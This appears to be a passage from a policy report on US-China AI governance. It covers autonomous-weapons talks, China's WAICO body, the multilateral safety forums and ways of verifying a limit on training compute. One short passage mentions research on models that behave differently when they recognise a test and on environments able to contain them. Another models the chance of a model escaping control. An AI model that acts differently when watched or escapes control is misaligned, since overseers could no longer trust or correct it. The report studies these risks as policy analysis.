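An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so any member can block them.

In 2018 China said that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It then defined them very narrowly. By its definition, the weapon must:

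- be lethal
- act without any human control for its whole task
- be impossible to switch off
- kill regardless of conditions or targets
- learn in ways that go beyond what people expect

Few armies would want a weapon that they could not switch off, so a ban limited to such weapons would leave almost every practical system legal. In 2022 China proposed that governments prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It kept the narrow definition for the unacceptable group.

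The United States has opposed a new treaty and argues that the existing laws of war are enough. Its main rule is a Pentagon directive, updated in 2023, under which commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. China has endorsed a ban that would prohibit very little, and has published less about its internal procedures than the United States has.

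American policy may be loosening. In June 2026 Sputnik's *五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine to anticipate a move towards systems in which AI starts an action under human control. Under the current rules, people start the action. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was relaying unnamed Western media, so the details may be unreliable, but the reported change fits Hegseth's strategy.

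The two countries have also drifted away from the voluntary declarations that governments adopt at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain.

| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed the call to action | Endorsed it |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed the "blueprint for action" | Did not endorse it |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Did not endorse the declaration | Did not endorse it |

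Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the declaration. In 2023, the United States voted for a first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and China abstained. The United States voted against a later resolution in 2025. Smaller countries can keep writing principles without the United States and China, but those principles will have little effect on the two armed forces most likely to meet each other in a crisis.

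Rules on autonomous weapons would not have applied to the cargo ship error, because the chatbot neither chose a target by itself nor controlled a weapon. It gave information to people, and many of the AI systems the PLA is buying do the same. Diplomats have spent more than ten years discussing weapons that fire without a human decision, but much less time discussing software that misinforms the people who decide.

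## China's proposed world AI organization and the United Nations

Governments also discuss civilian AI at summits and in the United Nations, and China is now setting up its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 but gave few details. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, official media said WAICO would deepen cooperation on innovation, help poorer countries catch up and coordinate governance, and would "tentatively" have its headquarters in Shanghai. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited other governments to help design it.

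### From proposal to ratification

Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Beijing was stepping up preparations for the organization by June 2026. On 16 July, the day before that year's conference opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names senior officials from Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed at the end of the month: Dominica, Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

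The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members, Xinhua reported. He also promised to get the organisation running, so it was largely not yet operating at that point.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists WAICO's 37 members as of early August: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. It cites a Chinese estimate that they account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their share of the population is closer to 40 per cent, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

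None of the 37 belonged to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. WAICO also lacked India, Nigeria and Egypt, three of the most populous developing countries, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, two of the biggest spenders on AI outside the United States and China. It can claim to represent many poorer countries, but not the developing world as a whole.

### What WAICO can do

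The agreement creates only two bodies, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. According to SESEC, the Council can set up working groups and give observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation. The United States could therefore send observers without joining, if the Council agreed.

WAICO's funding and staffing are less clear. SESEC wrote in August that WAICO had not yet settled its leadership. Xinhua's July summary of the agreement mentions aims, functions, structure, voting procedure and membership, but no budget. China will probably pay most of the early costs because it is the host and has by far the largest economy among the members. That would get the organisation started sooner, but it would also give China more influence than its single seat on the Council would alone.

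Whether WAICO will make rules is uncertain. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, raises the possibility that it could adopt legally binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty (2026). If it did, he argues, the UN could hardly leave WAICO out of its deliberations on AI. But Xinhua describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and says that joining will not place "unnecessary" restrictions on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. That wording permits restrictions that members consider necessary, but an organisation that attracts members with such a promise will find it hard to regulate them strictly later.

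### Access first, safety second

WAICO's stated aims include safe and trustworthy AI, but its first priorities are mainly about access. Xinhua lists three:

- **Capacity.** WAICO will organise training, joint research and technical cooperation so that developing countries can use AI.
- **Matching.** It will connect countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage shared open-source projects.
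- **The UN.** It will support UN agreements on digital technology and development, and a larger UN role in governing AI.

None of these functions involves testing models for dangerous capabilities or responding to incidents. The closest is harmonising technical standards, which appears in RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary from a communications body of post-Soviet states. If those standards covered safety tests, a small country could check a model before using it in a hospital or power grid. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical ability, so they would depend on China or testers elsewhere to design the tests.

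The emphasis on access reflects what many governments want. Graylin and colleagues found that governments at a UN meeting on AI in July 2026 gave priority to building capacity, while most non-governmental groups put safety first. Countries with few data centres or AI engineers need more of both more urgently than they need rules about self-improving models.

Wider access to AI also suits Chinese companies, which need foreign customers. Many of the suppliers that WAICO recommends will presumably be Chinese, and countries that build public services on these suppliers' models may find switching costly. If WAICO spreads open-weight models without advice on testing and safeguards, it will also spread their risks.

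At the 2026 conference, Xi separately promised 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with the African Union and ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. China also announced AI partnerships with 28 countries. The training promise is easy to check but small. It provides 1,000 places a year, or between seven and eight for each of the 134 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN.

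### The 2025 action plan

The conference at which Li proposed WAICO also produced a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. It dealt with safety in more detail than WAICO's priorities do. According to Concordia AI, its proposals included:

- shared testing platforms whose results other countries would recognise
- a global framework for sharing information about threats
- risk assessments and emergency response
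- more research on making models safe and understandable
- safety guidelines for open-source developers

Mutual recognition of tests would be the most useful of these for the United States and China, because each country's testers currently use their own scales. But Concordia AI doubted how much the plan would achieve, because it appeared under the conference's name rather than the central government's and did not say who would carry it out.

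The next year's conference issued two more documents, an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan and an International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). China produces such plans more readily than it appoints people to carry them out. WAICO could change that by giving the 2025 proposals a permanent staff, though its announced priorities omit most of the safety measures.

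### Why China wants developing countries to have a vote

The action plan supports putting the UN at the centre of AI governance, as China did in its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. In the version of the initiative submitted to a UN commission, China (2025) called for equal emphasis on development and security. It also said that every country, whatever its size or political system, has an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress.

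The principled case for this is that people in Zambia or Laos will live with AI systems they had no part in designing, while a few rich countries dominate the meetings where governments discuss them. A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily complained in November that developing countries were badly under-represented. Guterres made the same point at the Shanghai conference when he said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

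China also benefits from the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote and none has a veto. The G77 accounts for more than two-thirds of the members. Many developing countries share China's dislike of technology restrictions, so Beijing can usually find a majority for wider access to AI. Such votes make US chip controls look like a privilege of rich countries, though they do not oblige Washington to relax the controls.

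CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, argues that China favours the parts of the international system run by governments over those that also include companies and civic groups. It thinks WAICO could make Chinese methods of governing AI seem normal, and that its members could then promote them in more influential bodies. Caixin Global (2026) points out that China also placed WAICO outside the UN system. This let China move faster and choose the headquarters, but it fits poorly with the claim that the UN should be at the centre.

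### Trump's rejection of global rules

At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He also said AI had harmful elements that people must manage carefully, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The administration had already taken Trump's position in September 2025, when his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. American companies lead the field, so common limits on the most powerful models would affect them first. The administration also fears that a body in which most members are not democracies would write Chinese-style controls on speech into global rules. That fear is reasonable,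 given how much of China's testing concerns political content, but it is a better argument against rules on what chatbots say about politics than against, for example, a rule to stop them from helping people make biological weapons.

The Trump administration accepts some multilateral arrangements on AI, but it prefers groups whose members it chooses and tasks that do not limit American developers. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI, with partners including Japan and South Korea. India joined two months later. Trump also told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that he would lead work on an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons, and said the UN could play a constructive role.

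PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by a Chinese open-source institute that contrasts China's open, inclusive approach with an American one of export controls and exclusive blocs. This overstates the difference, because Beijing has proposed its own approval procedure for sharing frontier models abroad. The two governments are also closer on binding rules than their speeches suggest, since Trump openly refuses such rules and China helped found an organisation that promises its members no unnecessary restrictions.

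### How each government has behaved elsewhere

The table compares the two countries' conduct in the main forums on AI safety and governance.

| Forum | United States | China | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Declaration on catastrophic risks; plan for a scientific report |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Signed the ministers' statement | Did not sign | Safety commitments by companies |
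| Network of AI safety institutes, from November 2024 | Founding member | Not a member | Joint tests of models |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Refused to sign | Signed | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Did not back it | Backed it | Review of the evidence on risks |
| UN scientific panel, February 2026 | Voted against appointing it | Voted in favour | Panel of 40 experts |
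| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Endorsed the declaration | Endorsed it | Voluntary cooperation, mostly on access and use |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Promises of outside testing and shared alerts |

China's record looks more cooperative since Trump returned to office in 2025, but many of the texts it signed required little. The United States has turned away from statements and UN bodies but remains in the network of safety institutes, where government testers try methods on the same models and compare results. That work is more useful for measuring dangerous abilities than most declarations. China is not in the network, but this is not entirely its own choice, because the members decide whom to invite.

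The scientific report is the clearest success among these forums. Governments at Bletchley Park asked for a shared account of the evidence, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has since led two full editions. American and Chinese experts both contributed to the first, published in January 2025. The Trump administration declined to back the second, but it was still published with support from about 30 countries and international organisations. The report gives American and Chinese officials the same summary of what is known, although neither government has to act on it.

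The UN panel has a similar task. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025, together with a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its 40 members summarise evidence without telling governments what to do. They serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from one country. Two are American and two are Chinese. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's powers.

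The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Graylin and colleagues, it was the first meeting of all UN members devoted to governing AI. Guterres promoted a fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing, and said more than 20 countries had nominated training centres for a UN network. These plans overlap heavily with WAICO's.

The Paris Call of 9 November came closer to the problems that the American and Chinese governments are discussing with each other. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common risk limits, and Google and Meta did not sign. The call can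 still bring some leading American laboratories into an alert system that their government has not joined, but without China or Chinese developers it cannot cover the most capable open-weight models.

### A backup for bilateral talks?

Supporters of multilateral bodies argue that they keep some cooperation going when Washington and Beijing are not talking directly. Two General Assembly resolutions from 2024 give this argument some support. In March, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI. In July, two months after the Geneva talks, the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Each country could support the other's text without appearing to give in to a rival.

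These bodies also let technical people meet under a neutral host. Several people at the 2026 Shanghai conference told Alvin Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. He considered this the most concrete opening for cooperation among many countries that he found there. Their interest does not commit the Chinese government, and Washington would probably object to a UN link.

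No large forum can replace direct contact between the US and China in an emergency, because neither government would want dozens of others to receive the details first. Large forums are better suited to less urgent work, such as agreeing on definitions and test methods.

### Two camps, or overlapping ones?

The opposite worry is that such bodies will divide the world into an American camp and a Chinese one. Graylin describes two readings of WAICO. In the first, China is building a rival institution to set standards and make other countries dependent before the UN agrees on anything binding. In the second, WAICO complements the UN because both aim to provide training and computing to poorer countries. He thinks the first is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what WAICO will do, and he recommends that outsiders engage with it rather than boycott it.

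Countries have not yet split cleanly into two camps. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of safety institutes, and Indonesia and Brazil joined WAICO while seeking OECD membership. Countries that can choose between American and Chinese technology have good reason not to take sides.

A division is more likely over standards. China's 2025 action plan supports writing them through established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. If WAICO does this, a developer could use one set of safety tests everywhere. If WAICO writes its own standards, countries that buy Chinese systems might adopt tests that American and European regulators do not accept, and each group would give little weight to the other's safety certificates. Western governments could object to such tests while the working groups are still drafting them, but only if they apply for observer status.

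### Guterres's one-year deadline

On 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

The UN's record suggests that deadline is optimistic. World leaders decided in principle to create the scientific panel and the Dialogue in September 2024. Diplomats took 11 months to agree on the terms and just over ten more to hold the first Dialogue, even though neither body can tell any country what to do. Over the same period, DeepSeek released V3, R1 and V4. WAICO moved faster, going from proposal to signing in just under a year, but its founders were mostly friendly governments and they postponed the difficult decisions.

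Independent oversight would be harder to agree on than any of this. Overseers would need access to companies' models and perhaps their computing centres, most of which are in the United States and China. Trump rejected global rules four days before Guterres spoke, and China has not offered outsiders such access. A framework of shared principles could be ready within a year, but governments have already signed several such frameworks.

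In that time, the UN panel could take on the smaller and more useful task of proposing definitions of a serious AI incident and of loss of control. The US and China need these definitions for their incident channel, but neither term has a published definition from them. They could use the panel's wording without accepting its authority, and the panel's American and Chinese members could tell the two governments early which definitions the other side might reject.

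## Joint safety research and checks on an AI agreement

American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than scientists from any other two countries. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety, though most American safety papers have no foreign authors. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) describe these ties in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

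Some researchers want the two governments to support more shared work of this kind. Others want them to limit the training of very large models and verify each other's compliance. Neither country would lose much if shared research failed. A limit on training could prevent far more harm, but a country that kept to it while its rival cheated would fall behind.

### Which research helps a rival least?

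Bucknall and 21 co-authors, all at Western institutions, considered four kinds of joint work. Verification research develops ways to check claims about AI systems and chips. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure includes shared software and computing clusters. Evaluations test what models can do. The table gives their rating of each risk.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Reveals other secrets | Gives an opening for sabotage |
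|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Joint work on evaluations scores worse than joint work on verification, partly because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A government that shared its best testing techniques might therefore help its rival build a stronger model.

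The main danger in verification research is that one side could plant a hidden flaw in a jointly designed device and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose publishing the designs and paying outsiders to look for flaws. Protocols are the safest area because they mostly record what both sides already know, but this also limits what either side can learn from them. The ratings in the table are expert judgements and do not cover benefits, so they are more useful for judging whether work is safe to share than whether it is worth sharing.

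In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks made both countries safer, and American officials could explain them without revealing how the weapons worked. Few AI safety techniques are as easy to separate from the technology they protect.

### What the two countries' documents have in common

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for concerns the two countries share. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and legal scholars, and sorted 430 passages by the risk or remedy each discussed. Two authors then judged whether the countries' views overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly.

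The overlap was strong on making AI reliable, telling users how it works, using AI to improve safety, and consulting people outside government. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations and outside audits, and weak on privacy, legal liability and requirements to disclose information.

A moderate rating can hide an important difference in what each country tests for. CAICT tested models for answers about hazardous chemicals, but classed these as illegal content alongside gambling and pornography. American officials were more interested in whether AI made a weapon easier to build than it already was with the internet. Counting forbidden answers is enough for the first aim, but the second requires measuring how much further a person gets with the model's help.

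The comparison is also dated. It uses documents collected in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden order that Trump has since rescinded. Since then, Chinese institutes and companies have done much more testing for dangerous capabilities. The overlap among scientists on that subject may now be larger than the study found, and the overlap between governments on subjects such as bias may be smaller.

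Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss tests for capabilities that threaten national security, and ways to keep advanced AI from criminals and terrorists. They would leave ordinary product safety to standards bodies, and leave compute thresholds and model registration to unofficial dialogues. Officials can follow this advice and still heed the warning by Bucknall and colleagues about evaluations if they agree on which dangers to test for and which results should alarm them, without exchanging their test questions or best techniques.

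### Joint testing for biological misuse

In February 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association called for joint international assessments of biological risks, including those from AI (*NTI CACDA Joint Statement 2026*). Jack Goldsmith, an AI governance specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that governments have largely neglected the biological risks of open-weight models. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) cite an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help making biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

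"Joint testing" could mean several things, however. Applying the four risks from Bucknall and colleagues to each gives roughly the following result.

| Form of cooperation | What a rival could gain | Prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Compare published methods and agree how to report results | Very little | Already under way |
| Test the same open model separately and compare scores | Some idea of the other side's testing skill | Feasible now |
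| Exchange questions and testing techniques | Specialist knowledge about pathogens, and ways to get more from a model | Unwise except for harmless practice questions |
| Test a closed model together | Knowledge of the model's best abilities and the weak points in its safeguards | Politically out of reach |

NTI has started work of the first kind with Concordia AI. Their working group brings together testers from China, the United States, Britain and the European Union to agree on terms and on the minimum that testers should report. This is useful because a model that can search the internet may do much better than the same model without it, so two testers could report different dangers for the same model only because their test conditions differ.

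American law is an obstacle to the most ambitious form of joint safety research, in which Chinese testers would examine American models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models. Brookings noted in July that the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users, so Chinese testers could hardly examine it.

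Methods of testing for loss of control may be easier to share than methods of testing for biological risks. The Carnegie Endowment recommends exchanges on both. In October, Matt Sheehan told an audience at Brookings that the two countries could compare ways to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. China Daily also quoted him asking how to build test environments "that are actually going to constrain these models". Laboratories in both countries need to solve this problem, and an evaluator can explain most of it without discussing pathogens. The research would still give companies a small commercial benefit, because a developer that can contain an agent can deploy it sooner.

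Safeguards for open models are another candidate for joint research. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander point out in their Brookings article that nobody yet knows how to make safeguards survive once users can modify a model, and they favour US-China work on the problem. Chinese developers would benefit most, but the work would also protect Americans from misuse of Chinese models.

### What a limit on training would cover

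Even with better tests, either country could still build a model that both considered too dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues (2025), proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the size of training runs and ban some AI research. Under the proposal, people could keep using existing AI applications that are safe.

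*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this plan with seven others. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor clusters of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Another proposal sets the ban at 10²⁵ operations, and two set it at 10²⁷. DeepSeek used about three times the lowest limit to train V3 in 2024, so that limit would forbid a repeat of the run. The highest limit is about 300 times what V3 used and would not affect most current developers.

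A limit on training compute is a crude measure of danger. An efficient developer could build a dangerous model while staying below it, and Scher and Thiergart (2025) concede in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a developer might eventually show that a large training run was safe. The limit is still useful because governments have no agreed way to measure danger directly.

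The table summarises the main ways to check compliance. No single method covers everything.

| Method | What it detects | Secrets it exposes | How a country might evade it | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Chips that go missing | How much compute each company owns | Keep some chips off the register from the start | Makers keep sales records, but there is no shared register |
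| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared chips at a known site | Layout, equipment and security systems | Use another site, or move chips between visits | Yes, if the host allows it |
| Power use | Large sites; with sensors, perhaps the kind of work | A site's activity and capacity | Generate power privately, or disguise the work | Meters do; sensors for this purpose are experimental |
| Satellite images | Large buildings and cooling equipment | Little that is not already visible | Build small, or hide the cooling | Yes |
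| Records from the chips | Where a chip is and what it ran | Possibly code, data and models | Tamper with the chip or its software | Some security features do; a version both sides trust does not |
| Partial re-running of training | False accounts of a training run | Code, data and weights, unless protected | Forge records, or train elsewhere | In research |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false records | Whatever the person reveals | Tell few people, and intimidate them | Governments could start programmes now |

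### Finding the chips

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the work by Scher and Thiergart recommends tracking chips more than data centres, because many data centres are never used to train AI and few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the supply chain depends on a handful of companies, including TSMC, ASML and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors at those companies could record nearly every new chip made outside China. China would also have to admit inspectors to its own factories, and it has given no sign that it will.

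Chips already in use are harder to trace. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and matched 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. Accounting for these would be particularly awkward because chips have been smuggled into China, and Beijing would have to declare imports that Washington considers illegal.

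Inspectors could check a declared site without examining every machine. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how the US Commerce Department might do this to enforce its chip controls. The company first submits its records, then inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample with the list and report any discrepancies. If one chip in 100 had gone missing from a large site, a sample of 300 would reveal at least one gap with a probability of:

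1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Sampling works well against theft from a declared site, but it can't reveal an undeclared data centre. To find those, governments would start with satellites. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images but missed all the smaller ones. That was a single experiment, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

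Which limits are enforceable depends on how large a site must be for satellites to find it. The time a hidden site would need to reach each of three proposed limits depends on the speed of its chips, assumed here to be 40 per cent of the H100's rated 989 trillion operations a second.

| Hidden site | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations | Chance of finding it by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
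| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years | Poor |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Good, unless someone has disguised it |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months | Very good, though not certain |

Satellites would therefore make the highest limit hard to break secretly, because a hidden site would have to be enormous or run for years. They would do little to stop a country from exceeding the lowest limit, because 1,000 chips could do so in a month. The lower limits matter more over time, as developers learn to achieve the same capabilities with less computation.

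Electricity records have similar limits. Data centres draw unusually steady power day and night, but so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors could use the records to decide which buildings to visit, if the power company cooperated and the site did not generate its own electricity.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Most chips used to answer users' questions can also train a model, so an operator could truthfully declare every chip and still pass off a forbidden training run as ordinary customer traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at RAND, analyses this problem and proposes six layers of checks: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, power and other physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.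 The layers are largely independent, so a cheat who defeated one could still be caught by the others.

In principle, a chip's built-in security features could provide the most exact record of what it had done, but they are also the hardest for rivals to trust. China has already accused Nvidia of selling it chips with security flaws, and the United States would be just as reluctant to rely on records from Huawei's chips. Sensors and network devices outside the chip avoid part of this problem, because both sides could inspect their design and attach them to existing machines.

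Physical sensors are meant to tell different kinds of work apart by their patterns of power use. In training, many chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, while customer traffic is less regular. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used detailed measurements from an Nvidia H200, including some in which the chip trained a model while supposedly answering requests. That is the right kind of test, but inspectors would have to repeat it across thousands of chips while an operator tried to fool them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that operators could disguise forbidden work much as users trick chatbots into giving forbidden answers.

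A recording of network traffic would give inspectors stronger evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster, without requiring the two sides to trust the same processor. Someone would still need to work out from the recording whether the cluster had done what its operator declared, and whether the agreement allowed that activity.

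Partial re-running is one way to check the declaration:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, with the data and code it used. It gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy to expose later changes.
2. The inspectors choose a few stretches of the training at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust repeats those stretches and compares the results with the next saved copies.
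4. The inspectors add up all the declared work and compare it with the amount the chips could have done, as estimated from the power sensors. A large gap suggests hidden training.

Repeating a small part of a run takes far less computation than repeating all of it. But chips can produce slightly different results from the same calculation, so inspectors have to allow small discrepancies, and a cheat might hide a forgery among them. The trusted computer would also handle the developer's most valuable secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests using a data centre that both sides have checked and that can run such calculations without revealing their contents. Its authors think that with serious effort, governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years.

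Whistleblowers could expose violations without any new technology. If 100 people knew about a forbidden project and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would do so. This estimate is too high for a secret military project, where the same fear could silence everyone. Whistleblowers would also be less likely to come forward in China, so the US would have to rely more on its spies there. China could learn much from the American press.

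Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but many of the devices don't exist yet. They expect it to remain possible to evade checks based on chips, network devices and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Verifying compliance with a limit agreed today would therefore depend mainly on inspections, satellites and informants.

### When does cheating pay?

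Verification does not have to be perfect to deter cheating. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 3 to a government, cheating without being caught is worth 5, and cheating and being caught is worth 1. If *p* is the chance of detection, the expected value of cheating is:

5 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 5 − 4p

This is more than 3 when *p* is below one half, so cheating is worthwhile only if the government thinks it will probably escape detection. Two independent methods that each catch 30 per cent of violations would be just enough to deter cheating, because together they catch 1 − 0.7² = 51 per cent. If a government could defeat both methods with the same trick, such as putting the site underground, the combined detection rate would be closer to 30 per cent.

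The terms of an AI agreement matter as much as the technology for detecting violations, because they affect how likely detection must be to deter cheating. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a limit that leaves it permanently in second place. If such a deal had a payoff of only 2 for China, inspectors would need a 75 per cent chance of catching a violation. Heavier penalties reduce the chance of detection needed. If being caught had a payoff of −3, a 25 per cent chance would deter a government that valued the agreement at 3.

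Now suppose that both governments fear an uncontrolled AI system. Undetected cheating gives a government a lead that raises its payoff from 3 points to 5, but it also creates a probability *q* that the new model escapes control, which would subtract 20 points. Assume that inspectors who detect a violation do so early enough to prevent an escape. Undetected cheating is then worth 5 − 20*q* points on average.

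| Chance of losing control (*q*) | Value of cheating unseen | Detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 50% |
| 5% | 4 | 33% |
| 10% | 3 | None |
| 15% | 2 | None |

Once the expected harm (20q) reaches the value of the lead, neither government gains by cheating on a rival that keeps the deal, even without monitoring. This holds only if each government fears its own models, because one that trusts its own laboratories and fears only its rival's will still want to cheat.

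Both sides still need verification even if they share the same fear, because each must also consider what the other is doing. In the last row of the table, undetected cheating is worth 2. Suppose that keeping the deal while the rival cheats is worth 0, and that cheating when the rival also cheats is worth 1. If *r* is the chance that the rival complies, and inspectors catch nobody, keeping the deal is worth 3r and cheating is worth 2r + (1 − r), or 1 + r. Keeping the deal is better only when *r* is above one half. Two frightened governments could therefore both keep racing because each doubts the other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) similarly argues that restraint is rational only for a government that is confident its rival is also constrained.

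The numbers are invented, and officials within real governments disagree about all of them. Those who think the danger is remote would put *q* near zero, which would again require a 50 per cent chance of detection. A false alarm could also lead one side to abandon a deal that the other was keeping.

### What inspection took in arms control

Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections once they wanted an agreement badly enough. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and each kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The later New START treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but the host first covered the warheads to hide their design. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries photographed each other's territory from the air with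 cameras of an agreed resolution.

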